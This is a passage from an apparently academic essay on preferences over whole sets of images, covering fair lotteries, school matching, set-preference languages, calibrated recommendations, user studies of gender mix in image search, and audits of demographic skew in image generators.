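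Harsanyi's more direct objection, summarised in Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, is that tossing a coin does not make the allocation any more equal, because one person still gets the good and the other gets nothing. This is a serious objection to a single toss, but it doesn't apply to a hundred pictures of software engineers. Anyone can count the women in the finished set, so a preference for a mixed set doesn't have to depend on unrealised chances. The cases also differ because the patients have claims to the kidney, whereas an invented engineer has no claim to appear in a picture. Diamond's example therefore shows that a preference for mixing can be coherent when the options tie, but his reason for mixing does not automatically apply to pictures.

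Segal and Larry Epstein kept expected utility for individuals but replaced the planner's independence axiom. This allows welfare to be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people with equal claims, a simple example is the product of their chances, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first person's chance. The group reward for mixed pairs in the previous section is twice this product.

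### Describing the outcome more fully

Other economists and philosophers, including John Broome, keep the axiom but describe the outcomes differently. They count receiving a kidney after a fair toss as a different outcome from receiving one by favour. The fair lottery then gives "person 1 after a fair toss" on heads and "person 2 after a fair toss" on tails, and both can be better than A. Step 3 fails, because swapping A for an equally good B no longer produces the fair lottery. Independence still holds. The preference for the fair lottery is also compatible with utilitarianism, since a planner can count unfair treatment as a loss of welfare for the person who suffers it.

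But the reply has problems. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but they point out that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether anyone can do it without contradiction. One difficulty is that expected utility theory normally compares every way of assigning outcomes to heads and tails. That includes an option that gives the kidney to "person 1 after a fair toss" whichever way the coin lands, and such a toss is not fair. Also, if any difference may go into the description, no pattern of choices can violate independence, so someone who wants the axiom to rule anything out must say which differences are legitimate.

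For a generator, the same approach would distinguish "a man, from a model that draws women half the time" from "a man, from a model that draws only men". A score can depend on such descriptions, but it would no longer be a single-output reward. A rater who sees two pictures also couldn't report that score, because the rater can't tell from them how often the model draws women.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat a chance as a good in its own right. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 60% of a kidney to each patient, the toss produces 1.2 units of welfare and giving the kidney outright produces 1. This can reverse if the patients dislike risk. In one of their examples, both patients weight a chance by its square, so a 50% chance is worth a quarter of a kidney. The toss then produces half a unit, and a planner who cares only about the total should not use it. Bradley and Stefánsson defend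 the higher valuation partly because it can explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. They also accept that when two patients value chances differently, the best lottery may favour one of them.

### When a school wants a mixed class

Economists who study matching, the assignment of students to schools or of doctors to hospitals, work with sets from the start, because a school admits a whole class. Asking a school to rank every possible class is impractical, so in most systems it ranks individual students. Alvin Roth gave the condition under which this is enough. A school's preferences over classes are responsive if, whenever two classes differ in a single student, the school prefers the class with the student it ranks higher. (It must also prefer filling a place with an acceptable student to leaving it empty.)

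A preference for a mixed class violates this condition. For example, a school might have two places and four applicants, the women $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the men $M_1$ and $M_2$.

- The school prefers $\{W_1, M_1\}$ to $\{W_1, W_2\}$. The classes differ only in the second student, so a responsive school must rank $M_1$ above $W_2$.
- The school also prefers $\{M_2, W_2\}$ to $\{M_2, M_1\}$. So it must rank $W_2$ above $M_1$.

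No ranking of the four students does both. If the school ranks $M_1$ and $W_2$ equally, a natural extension of the condition to ties makes it indifferent in both comparisons, so it no longer prefers a mixed class. This strengthens the argument about adding up scores. A sum of scores always gives responsive preferences, but responsiveness requires only that a better student makes a better class whoever else is in it, which is possible without sums or numbers.

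Economists therefore often describe the school by a choice function, a rule that specifies which students are admitted from each possible pool of applicants. Suppose the exam order is $M_1$, $M_2$, $W_1$, $W_2$. If the school admits the top two, it admits two men. If it reserves one of the two places for a woman, it admits $M_1$ and $W_1$. If no woman applies, the school can give the reserved place to $M_2$, whereas a cap of one man would leave the second place empty.

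A school's admission rule is substitutable if every student it admits would still be admitted after another applicant withdrew. When all schools have substitutable rules, there is always a stable assignment, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. The reserve rule is substitutable, but a rule that requires equal numbers of women and men is not, because it admits $M_1$ together with $W_1$ but rejects him if she withdraws and no other woman has applied. A stable assignment may not exist under such rules, which is one reason to use a reserve instead of an exact ratio when a school wants a mix.

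### Scoring quality and spread together

Computer scientists have also tried to derive preferences over sets from preferences over items. Brewka, Truszczynski and Woltran find in *Representing Preferences Among Sets* that this approach captures interesting general principles but can express only a limited range of preferences. The alternative is to specify preferences over sets directly.

desJardins and Wagstaff (2005), in *DD-PREF*, built a language for doing so, whose name stands for diversity and depth preferences. Their examples include a college that selects 100 students from 1,500 applications and a Mars rover that can send only fifteen images to Earth. The user describes each item by features, such as the percentage of an image that shows rock. For each feature $f$, the user gives a quality function $q_f$ that rates its values from 0 to 1, a desired diversity $d_f$ between 0 and 1,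 and a weight $w_f$. In the later version by Wagstaff, desJardins and Eaton (2010), in *Modeling and Learning User Preferences Over Sets*, with the weights scaled to add up to one, the value of a set $s$ is

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{x \in s}\sum_f w_f\,q_f(x_f) \;+\; \alpha \sum_f w_f\Big(1 - \big(d_f - \mathrm{div}_f(s)\big)^2\Big).$$

The first part is an average of scores for single items. The second compares the spread of each feature, $\mathrm{div}_f(s)$, with the spread the user asked for. (The 2005 paper prints the squared difference without the "1 minus", which would reward a set for missing the target.) When $\alpha$ = 0, only the item scores count. When $\alpha$ = 1, Wagstaff and colleagues note, the user has no preference for particular items and cares only about their distribution, as in the software engineer case.

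How well this works depends on how the user measures spread. For numerical features, DD-PREF checks how evenly the values fill the range between the lowest and highest in the set. When all the values are the same, this calculation is undefined, and DD-PREF by convention treats the set as perfectly even. If a developer coded women as 0 and men as 1, a hundred men would get a diversity of 1 and an even mix about 0.75. For categories, Wagstaff and colleagues suggest entropy, which measures unpredictability and works better here. Measured in bits, it is 1 for an even mix of two categories, 0.33 for 6 women among 100 pictures and 0 for no women. If every picture has quality 1, the desired diversity is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, these sets are worth 1, 0.77 and 0.5, although no picture is better than any other.

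A small test suggests that people differ in how much spread they want. desJardins and Wagstaff asked two users to pick the best 20 of 100 rover images, then tried to recover those picks using each user's top five from a separate ranking task. The program's selection came closest to one user's picks at $\alpha$ = 0.9 and to the other's at $\alpha$ = 0. On average, at most 8 of the 20 images matched, compared with 4 by chance. The program also scored the users' selections slightly lower than its own, so the features probably missed part of what the users liked.

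The 2010 paper also learns preferences from sets that a user has already chosen, but its method can mistake the mix a user wants for a judgment of which values are better. It assumes that the more often a value appears in the chosen sets, the better the user finds it. A similar rule for film genres, applied to someone whose chosen lists contain 70% romance and 30% action, would give romance a quality of 1 and action a quality of 0.43. But the viewer may like both genres equally and want to watch romance more often.

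### Matching a viewer's proportions

That viewer is the main example in Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). Someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get a list of about 70% romance and 30% action. Steck, who worked at Netflix, shows why a system designed only to predict the next film tends to recommend romance alone. If the two shares are the only information available, predicting romance every time is right 70% of the time, while predicting each genre in proportion is right only 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time.

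Knowing more about the films may not help. In a public data set of film ratings, Steck found that the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This viewer prefers romance to action by 70 to 30, a factor of about 2.33. Even the tenth romance film is therefore more likely to be watched than the most popular action film, so the most accurate list of ten contains no action films.

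Steck calls calibration a "list-property" and notes that systems trained on single items or pairs may not be able to learn it. He therefore adjusts the list afterwards. From the candidate films, the program looks for the list $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i \in I} s(i) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, q(I)\big),$$

where $s(i)$ is the predicted score of film $i$, $p$ contains the genre shares in the viewer's history, $q(I)$ contains the shares in the list, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. (Steck mixes a little of $p$ into $q$, so that the divergence stays finite when a genre is missing.) Unlike the KL penalty in the training of a generator, this divergence compares the list with a target mix. It is also sensitive to small categories, so showing 1% of a genre that the viewer watches 2% of the time counts as a larger error than showing 49% instead of 50%. Searching all possible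 lists would take too long, so the program adds one film at a time, each time taking the film that improves the total most.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) review 53 papers on the idea, including two that predate Steck's, in a survey also titled *Calibrated Recommendations*. They warn that old tastes may no longer matter and that calibration can reduce diversity. For example, a viewer who has watched only romance gets only romance. The program can calculate a target from the viewer's history, but the viewer may want something else.

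### Variety, proportion and fair procedure

Steck distinguishes calibration from diversity. With two genres, the most diverse list is half romance and half action, whatever the viewer has watched. A target entropy can't express the viewer's proportions either, because a list with 70% romance and one with 70% action both have an entropy of 0.88. A user of DD-PREF could break the tie by giving romance a higher quality, but that would record romance films as better films. Steck compromises between calibration and diversity by averaging the viewer's proportions with a more even distribution. For example, weighting 70/30 and 50/50 equally gives a target of 60/40.

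Diamond's coin toss expresses a third kind of wish, for a fair way of choosing. Suppose that a college has ten places and 100 equally qualified applicants, 30 women and 70 men. People who want different things from the class will rank these three differently:

| Class and how the college chose it | Wanting variety | Wanting the applicants' proportions | Wanting equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 women and 5 men, picked by an official | 1st | 2nd | joint last |
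| 3 women and 7 men, picked by an official | 2nd | 1st | joint last |
| 1 woman and 9 men, drawn by lot from all 100 | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

In the column for proportions, the first and third classes both miss the target by two places. Steck's measure ranks the even class higher because it penalises a shortage in the smaller group more heavily. The last column doesn't rank the classes by their members. If the official had picked the same one woman and nine men, someone who wants equal chances would object to that class too.

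Some of these wishes are compatible. The college could draw three of the 30 women and seven of the 70 men by lot, which guarantees the applicants' proportions and gives every applicant a 10% chance. A simple lottery among all 100 gives the same chances but produces exactly three women only 28% of the time. Guaranteed variety is harder to combine with equal chances. If the college always admits five women and five men, each woman has a 17% chance and each man a 7% chance.

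A generator can also satisfy one wish and fail another. Suppose it tossed a coin once for each user and then drew only women or only men for that user. Each picture would have an even chance of showing a woman, and the mix across many users would be close to half and half, but every user who asked for a hundred software engineers would get all women or all men.

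## What people prefer when they are shown sets of images

It is coherent to want variety, proportion or equal chances, but a developer also needs to know which ones users want. To find out, researchers have to show people whole sets of images and record their judgements. Some of this work predates today's image generators and concerns image search, which raises the same issue because a page of results shows many pictures at once.

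### Search results for occupations

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) examines how Google's image results depict women and men at work. US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the gender of the people in the top 100 results for each occupation on a list. The researchers then compared the shares of women and men with US employment statistics for the 45 occupations that passed their filters. An occupation with equal numbers of women and men had about 45% women in its results. The results also seemed to exaggerate the majority gender's share of each occupation, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06).

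The study used artificial result pages of eight images each to test how people judge the mix of men and women. An occupation had up to seven versions: all men, all women, half and half, Google's proportions, the real workforce's proportions, and the reverse of the last two. Each participant saw only one version per occupation, so that nobody would notice the manipulation. Participants picked one image for an imaginary business presentation and then rated from 1 to 5 how well the whole page matched the search term.

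Participants gave higher ratings to pages with more people of the gender that dominates the occupation. For an occupation with 20% women, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.3 times as high for an all-male page as for an all-female page. For an occupation with 80% women, the odds were about 7.4 times as high for the all-female page. These figures are calculated from the published coefficients for female raters, and men's ratings didn't differ significantly. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, there was no significant difference between the all-male and all-female pages.

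The pictures of women and men sometimes differed in quality. Many of the images of female construction workers, for example, were sexualised caricatures. Kay and colleagues therefore had people rate each picture on eight adjectives, such as "competent" and "weird", and adjusted for these ratings. The adjustment may hide part of the stereotype, since a rater may call a woman less competent only because she looks out of place in the job.

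Even after the adjustment, participants were more likely to choose an image for their presentation if it showed the majority gender. For an occupation with 20% women, the coefficients imply that the odds of choosing a picture of a man were about 1.4 times the odds of choosing a similar picture of a woman. This supports the earlier supposition that raters who must choose between equally good pictures lean towards the more typical one, though these participants chose from eight images rather than two.

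### Liking the majority or liking the real proportions

Kay and colleagues' analysis of these ratings could not have detected a preference for mixed sets, though the ratings seem to count against one. They modelled the rating as a linear function of the share of women on the page, with a slope that depends on the occupation. The best page in such a model is always all men or all women, as it is when each image is scored separately and the scores are added.

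Write $s$ for the share of women on the page and $b$ for their share in the occupation. Suppose that raters want the page to match the workforce and mark it down by the squared difference:

$$-c\,(s-b)^2 = -c\,s^2 + 2c\,b\,s - c\,b^2,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Apart from the half-and-half page, the artificial pages came in mirrored pairs, so a straight line fitted to $-cs^2$ has a slope of about $-c$. The whole slope in $s$ is then $c(2b-1)$, which is negative when women are the minority in the occupation and positive when they are the majority. Now suppose instead that raters simply want as many people of the majority gender as possible, and want this more strongly the larger the majority is. The slope is again proportional to $2b-1$.

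The estimated slope, $-2.255 + 5.321\,b$, differs from $2.66\,(2b-1)$ by less than the margin of error, so both explanations fit. They differ on which page is best. In an occupation with 20% women, raters who want a match would prefer one or two women among the eight images, and raters who follow the majority would prefer none. Balanced occupations offer the clearest test, because raters who want a match would rate the half-and-half page above both uniform pages, while raters who follow the majority would rate all three equally. The experiment included half-and-half pages, so its original ratings could help settle the question.

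### Effects on what people believe

Kay and colleagues also tested whether a page of images changes beliefs about an occupation. They asked participants to estimate the percentage of women in various careers, and mixed in other questions to disguise the purpose. Two weeks later, participants saw artificial pages of images for the same careers and estimated again. The first estimates were fairly accurate, and the real proportions explained about 72% of the variation in them. The second estimates depended mostly on the first, but the mix on the page had a weight of about 7%. By this measure, replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would raise the estimate by about seven percentage points. Participants answered immediately after seeing the page, so the shift could fade within days or build up over years of searching.

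Exposure through images may matter more than through text. According to PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024), researchers at Berkeley's Haas business school found gender bias to be over four times stronger in online images than in text. Both findings give people a reason to care about the mix, but they may not care, since someone whose estimate moves by a few points may never notice.

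### Who objects to a skewed set

In *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (2018), Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues showed grids of nine Google images to 280 people in the UK, the US and India. They first asked participants to describe each grid, without mentioning search engines or bias. They later revealed the search term and asked how objective the results were, from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective). They counted answers from 1 to 4, including the midpoint, as "not objective".

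| Search term | Who the images mostly show | Participants who answered "not objective" |
|---|---|---|
| hot air balloon | (neutral comparison) | 28 (10%) |
| smart person | men | 70 (25%) |
| aggressive person | men | 59 (21%) |
| warm person | women | 92 (33%) |
| anxious person | women | 60 (21%) |

More participants objected to the skewed grids than to the balloons, but at least two thirds accepted each skewed grid as objective. They couldn't have been deferring to employment figures, because no such figures exist for smart or warm people.

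Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on sexism. One of its two scales measures benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of women. With each extra unit on this scale, the odds of objecting fell by about 54% for "smart person" and 40% for "warm person", after adjustment for country, age, gender and experience. The other scale, hostile sexism, did not predict objections in these models, and neither scale predicted objections to the two grids for negative traits. Participants who correctly guessed the search terms "smart" and "warm" also had higher average scores on both scales, perhaps because a grid of men looks more like "smart person" to someone who already makes that association.

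This disagreement complicates the use of set judgements for training. If a quarter of raters object to an all-male set and the others see no problem, a group reward fitted to the pooled answers will score such sets slightly lower, which may not reflect either group's view. Pooled comparisons of single pictures have the same weakness. Here, raters' answers also vary with their attitudes to women, so a developer who recruits different raters may get a different reward.

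### Asking which set is fairer

Li and colleagues compared pairs of five-image sets made for the same prompt, one from SDXL and the other from SDXL after their own training. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. They chose which set was "more diverse and fair" in its representation of identity and which had the better images overall, and could call the sets equal on either question. They generally favoured the newly trained model on diversity and fairness and found the two models about equal in quality.

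This result is close to the software engineer example, since raters judged one set better in some respect even though its images were no better overall. But the raters were told to consider race, gender and other visible markers of identity. A rater who would not otherwise have noticed the mix of people could still count faces and give the expected answer.

The first question also combines variety and proportion, which can conflict, and the form has no way to record a separate answer for each. For an occupation with 20% women, a set of five images with three women is more diverse than a set with one, but a worker who thinks a fair set reflects the workforce would call the set with one woman fairer.

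A set of five images is also weak evidence about the model that produced it. A generator that draws women 6% of the time produces five men in 73% of its sets. But even a balanced generator produces five people of the same gender in 6% of sets and a four-to-one split in another 31%. A judge who sees one set cannot tell whether a four-to-one split comes from a skewed generator or from chance.

### Asking which set is more varied

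In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) asked participants only about variety. Their method adjusts a diffusion model's starting random noise so that four pictures for the same prompt differ more from each other. Participants saw two grids of four images and chose the one with "higher variety". The test covered 80 prompts for single objects, with ten answers for each comparison.

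| Generator | Wins against ordinary sampling | Wins against an earlier method for choosing varied images |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 90% | 77.5% |
| SANA-Sprint | 85% | 66.25% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 88.75% | 91.25% |

The figures are all multiples of one eightieth, so each is probably the share of prompts on which the method won. If so, a prompt won with six votes out of ten counts as much as one won unanimously. Harrington and colleagues call these figures "human preference win rates", but no participant said which grid they preferred.

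The procedure sometimes failed by blurring an image to increase one measure of difference, or by giving the pictures plain backgrounds in different colours to increase another. Few users would want either. Even when the method works, it may reduce quality. With the generator Flux.1, the effective number of distinct images in a set of four rose from 2.0 to 2.8, while the average on a quality score trained on human judgements fell slightly, from 0.304 to 0.293. Some users would accept that exchange and others wouldn't, but both groups would give the same answer if asked about variety.

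A varied set can also lack the kind of variety that someone wants. Li and colleagues note that pictures of doctors who are all white men still count as diverse in one sense if the hairstyles, camera angles and backgrounds differ.

A user should sometimes prefer a less varied set of outputs, even when fairness is not in dispute. Suppose a user wants independent random digits. A model that picks each digit independently, with equal probability, gives about 6.5 different digits in ten answers on average. A model that gives every digit exactly once produces a more varied list, but the user should prefer the first model because its digits are independent.

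### A question that would reveal a set preference

Researchers could ask more directly which of two sets a person would rather the generator had produced. They would also have to ask the same person to compare single pictures, to check that the person has no preference between them. None of the four experiments included both questions.

The question would still need careful wording, because people can answer according to what they want for themselves or for the public. A designer who needs one picture for a brochure may not mind if the other ninety-nine all show men, but may object to a generator that shows millions of schoolchildren only male engineers. Asking about the designer's own use would miss that objection, while asking what the public should see would overstate how much the designer would pay for a mixed set.

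### Which mix should a generator produce?

People who agree that a uniform set is worse can still want different mixes. Kay and colleagues describe three options for a search engine, but decline to choose among them: keep or exaggerate the stereotype, match the real workforce, or show equal numbers. In *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington news article about the study, Munson says that designers may reach different conclusions but should at least make the choice consciously.

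Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, leave the choice to the user. Their system takes a declared target, such as equal shares or national or worldwide statistics, and divides the images among prompts that name the groups in those proportions. When the target is set in terms of skin tone, they measure the error as

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the images and $q_i$ is its share in the target. The same formula shows how much depends on the target. Take an imaginary occupation with 20% women in the user's country and 40% worldwide:

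| Women in the images | Error against the user's country | Error against the world | Error against equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

Each row meets one of the three standards exactly but not the other two. A compromise of 35% women would meet none of them exactly, but its largest error would be only 0.045.

#### Equal shares

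Equal shares require no statistics, and they make even a small set likely to include every group. Nizam and Davis use equal shares when no population figures exist, as for the prompt "a smiling person". They also use them for "a person suspected of a crime". The United States has arrest records, but these partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so a generator that matched them would repeat any bias in policing.

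The main objection to showing equal shares of women and men is that it misrepresents most occupations. If pages of images shift beliefs by as much as Kay and colleagues measured, showing 50% women instead of 20% would raise a viewer's estimate by about two percentage points. This error is small and could offset the opposite error from stereotyped images elsewhere.

Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. Li and colleagues use six racial categories, which would give white people about 17% of the images. In an example from Nizam and Davis, a language model divides doctors into White, Asian, Black and Other, which would give white people 25%. An equal split between women and men leaves out non-binary people, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own classifier.

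#### The real workforce

Someone who wants pictures to reflect the world can use employment statistics as a target. The ratings of search results give this target some support, if participants rated pages highly because they matched the workforce and not just because they were full of the majority group. The target also gives a developer a figure to check, which makes it easier to defend than a preference for balance.

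But the developer has to choose a country and a year. Kay and colleagues used US figures and therefore recruited only US participants. Nizam and Davis use worldwide figures by default where they exist, and rely on a language model to find them, which they say may introduce errors. In their example for doctors, the model gives 5.8% Black and 55.2% White. A set of 100 pictures matching those figures would include about six Black doctors, compared with 25 if the four racial categories had equal shares. Even an exact match doesn't determine the range of skin tones, because people in the same racial category differ in skin tone.

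A deeper objection is that the present workforce may itself result from stereotypes. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which holds that repeated exposure to media portrayals shapes viewers' beliefs about the world and about which careers are open to people like them. If so, copying today's proportions may help preserve them. The 7% weight in their experiment is consistent with this theory but doesn't test it, since they didn't measure career choices or long-term effects.

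In small sets, the workforce target can also look the same as a stereotype. If a generator draws women 20% of the time and shows four pictures per set, 41% of sets will show only men. A user who makes only one request may therefore never see a woman.

#### The user's own population

A nurse in Lagos who wants a poster of a doctor probably expects a doctor who could work in Lagos. Local demographic proportions serve that nurse better than a worldwide average or US figures, which are the easiest to find. They also avoid imposing one country's categories on everyone.

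However, the user's location is a poor guide to the audience, since the same nurse may be preparing a leaflet for patients in London. Using local proportions also means that users rarely see small minorities from their own country. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a set of four pictures includes none of its members 92% of the time. Letting users state their own target solves the problem of location, but Nizam and Davis warn that someone could use this control to exclude a group altogether.

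#### Historical accuracy

When a prompt names a time or an office, the right mix of images depends on how the developer reads the prompt. Li and colleagues discuss "the president of the United States". One view is that nobody should assume a free democracy's leader has to be a man. The other is that a picture of a female president could misrepresent the facts, because no woman had held the office when they wrote. In the first view, the prompt describes an office that anyone may hold, and in the second it refers to the people who have held it. The second reading is much more natural for a president in the 1800s. Li and colleagues avoid such prompts, but a public image generator has to respond to them, as Google found with Gemini in 2024.

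If the factual reading is right, a picture of a woman as president in the 1800s is a worse answer on its own, so this case doesn't involve a set preference. Raters can reject the picture in an ordinary comparison, and a single-output reward can learn to penalize it. "A doctor in the 1920s" is harder because some women practised medicine then. No single picture of a woman is a mistake, but a set with half women would give a false impression of the period. Historical accuracy then becomes a target mix like the others, and setting it requires statistics that may be difficult to find.

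#### How far people disagree

None of the experiments described here asked people to choose between these targets, so the evidence on public opinion is indirect. The US participants who rated search results favoured pages that leaned towards the majority in each occupation, which is some evidence that users don't expect equal shares. But they were judging how well a page matched a search term, and a person can expect one mix while thinking that another would be better. In the study across three countries, 25% to 33% of participants objected to grids that mostly showed men as smart or women as warm. Their objections don't show whether they wanted the underrepresented gender to make up half of the grid, a little less than half, or just a few of the images.

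### How much data on sets exists

These studies collected far fewer judgements than exist for single images. Harrington and colleagues compared each of three generators with two alternatives. At ten answers per prompt, that makes 4,800 answers, all about variety. Otterbacher and colleagues published 2,811 responses about search terms and objectivity from 281 people. The second version of Pick-a-Pic, by contrast, has over 850,000 pairs of single images.

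The training data for PopAlign do not show which sets people prefer. Li and colleagues created the preferred sets by rule, using prompts that name a gender or race, and had software check the results. They assumed that these sets were preferable to ordinary ones and left collecting people's preferences to future work because of the cost.

In the proposed procedure, a person starts with a set of images, and a program suggests replacing one image at a time. The person accepts each replacement that makes the set look fairer and stops when the balance seems right. This would reveal the person's target more directly than comparisons between finished sets, because the final set is the one the person chose to stop at. It would still be a target for fairness, unless the instructions asked people to stop at the set they would most like to receive.

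Comparing finished sets would require many answers. A set of eight pictures can contain zero to eight women, which gives nine possible mixes and 36 pairs of mixes to compare. With 100 answers per pair, one prompt would require 3,600 answers. Li and colleagues trained on 300 prompts, which would require more than a million answers for gender alone, and asking about race would add more. Researchers could reduce the number of answers by assuming that preferences follow a smooth curve with one peak, or that similar occupations have similar curves. They would first have to test those assumptions on a few prompts, with enough raters to see whether people's curves peak in the same place.

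## What deployed image generators produce

One picture can't show whether a generator meets a given target mix, so researchers who audit generators repeat the same prompt many times. A person or a classifier (a program trained to sort images) assigns each depicted person to a category, and the researchers summarise the share in each category. The result depends on how they summarise the shares, how many pictures they use and how accurate the sorting is.

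### Summarising the shares

Li and colleagues' count of 6 women among 100 doctors can serve as an example. For one prompt and two categories, the share of women is the clearest summary. Auditors who compare many prompts, or more categories, usually want a single number. Write $p_i$ for the share of category $i$ in the images, $q_i$ for its share in the target and $K$ for the number of categories. Common choices are:

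- the Simpson index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is the probability that two pictures drawn at random show people from different categories;
- normalised entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i / \log K$, which runs from 0 for a single category to 1 for equal shares;
- the squared distance from a target, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$, which Nizam and Davis use for skin tones.

For the doctors, the Simpson index is $1 - 0.06^2 - 0.94^2 = 0.11$ and the squared distance from equal shares is $0.44^2 + 0.44^2 = 0.39$.

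| Women in 100 pictures | Simpson index | Normalised entropy | Distance from equal shares | Distance from 40% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 94 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

With two categories, the Simpson index equals $2p(1-p)$, the expected value of the group reward for mixed pairs. The distance from equal shares adds no information, because it and the Simpson index always sum to $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 here. Both measures, like entropy, have the same value for 6 women as for 94. Only the last column differs between the two cases, and computing it requires choosing a target. An auditor who reports entropy as a measure of fairness has also chosen a target, which is equal shares.

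Entropy falls more sharply than the Simpson index when a category disappears. If the share of women falls from 50% to 44%, entropy drops by 0.01 and the Simpson index by 0.007. If it falls from 6% to zero, entropy drops by 0.33 and the Simpson index by 0.11. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy for its benchmark because entropy reacts strongly when a group vanishes.

### How many pictures an audit needs

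A user who asks for ten software engineers and gets ten men has learned little about how often the generator draws women. If it draws a woman with probability $p$, ten pictures show no women with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. This is still 5% at $p$ = 26%, so at 95% confidence the true share of women could be as high as 26%. With no women in $n$ pictures, the upper limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ for larger samples, which is about 3% for 100 pictures and 1% for 300.

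Estimating shares near 50% takes larger samples. With 100 pictures, an observed share of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and reducing that margin to three points takes more than 1,000 pictures. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing a generator that draws 40% women from one that draws 50% needs almost 400 pictures from each.

Small samples also make every generator look less balanced than it is. Ten pictures from a perfectly balanced generator usually don't split five to five, so their average Simpson index is 0.45 instead of 0.5, and their average squared distance from equal shares is 0.05 instead of 0. An auditor who tests a generator with 100 pictures per prompt will therefore, on average, rate it as more balanced than an auditor who tests it with 10.

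### Sorting the people in the pictures

Audits of thousands of pictures usually rely on classifiers, which make mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on about 120,000 images, about 20,000 of them from image generators, and tested it on 518 generated pictures that people had labelled. It matched the labels for gender on 97.9% of the pictures, for age on 95.4%, for race on 92.3%, and for all three on 89.7%. FairFace, an older classifier trained on photographs, matched the gender label on 92.1% of the same pictures.

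Even errors of this size can distort a skewed mix. Suppose that a classifier mistakes women for men as often as men for women. With FairFace's error rate, a generator that draws women 6% of the time would appear to draw them 13% of the time, because there are so many men to misclassify. With the newer classifier, the figure would be 7.9%. An auditor who knows the error rate $e$ can recover the true share as

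$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

The correction fails if the classifier's error rate depends on the prompt. A classifier that tends to label people in hard hats as men would undercount women among builders more than among teachers, so the results would reflect its stereotype as well as the generator's.

The categories also limit what an audit can find. Chen and colleagues sort everyone as female or male, into three age bands and into five racial groups. They merge Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because annotators agreed least about these two groups, so a generator that never depicts Latino people could get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also discard pictures with partly hidden faces. Nizam and Davis measure skin tone instead, since nobody can reliably infer race from a picture, but they acknowledge that lighting and artistic style affect their measurements.

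*Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, generated pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and compared the variation among them with the variation among pictures of different professions. Because the audit didn't assign a gender or race to individual figures, it couldn't mislabel them, but its results are harder to compare with employment statistics, which use those categories.

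### What audits have found

The early audits covered models that companies have since replaced several times. Nizam and Davis describe *Stable Bias* as a large audit of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators. They report that it found persistent skews even when the prompts contained no demographic cue. Bianchi and colleagues, also in 2023, found that images generated from prompts for occupations and character traits amplified existing gender and racial disparities. According to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), they also found that explicitly asking for a picture that contradicted the stereotype had only a limited effect.

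*The Digital Mirror* (2025) reviews other work from this period. In a sample of 99 images from nine generators, women appeared in 7% of the pictures of doctors. The sample also covered lawyers, engineers and scientists, so the figure for doctors may come from only a few dozen pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones. In the latter, it also drew women smiling and with their heads tilted down more often than men. A generator could show this difference even if it drew the right share of women, so measuring shares would not detect it.

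#### Occupations

Newer image generators still mostly show workers as men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers four generations of Stable Diffusion and 20 occupations, with 100 pictures of each occupation per model. Men appear in 76.4% of the 8,000 pictures, and in 57.6% even for historically female occupations. For occupations with a nearly even workforce, such as scientist and cleaner, the share of women in the pictures is 26 to 47 percentage points below their actual share in the US. In Kay and colleagues' 2015 study of image search, the gap for a balanced occupation was about five points. The two studies used different occupations, but their gaps differ enough to suggest that these generators are more skewed than the search results were.

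SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was more skewed than both the older SD 1.5 and the newer SD 3 Medium, so the skew did not shrink steadily from one generation to the next. These differences are small, with effect sizes of 0.05 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a preliminary comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less skewed on four of five occupations.

Midjourney, a commercial generator, gives a similar total. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), it drew a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures for 67 occupations with no gender specified. The share varied with the wording of the prompt, from 82.1% when it named the occupation to 65.7% when it described the role. But the audit used only one picture per occupation for each wording, so it measures how Midjourney distributes women and men across occupations, not the mix a user would get by repeating one prompt. A generator that always drew a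 woman for some occupations and always a man for the rest could produce the same total.

#### Neutral and loaded prompts

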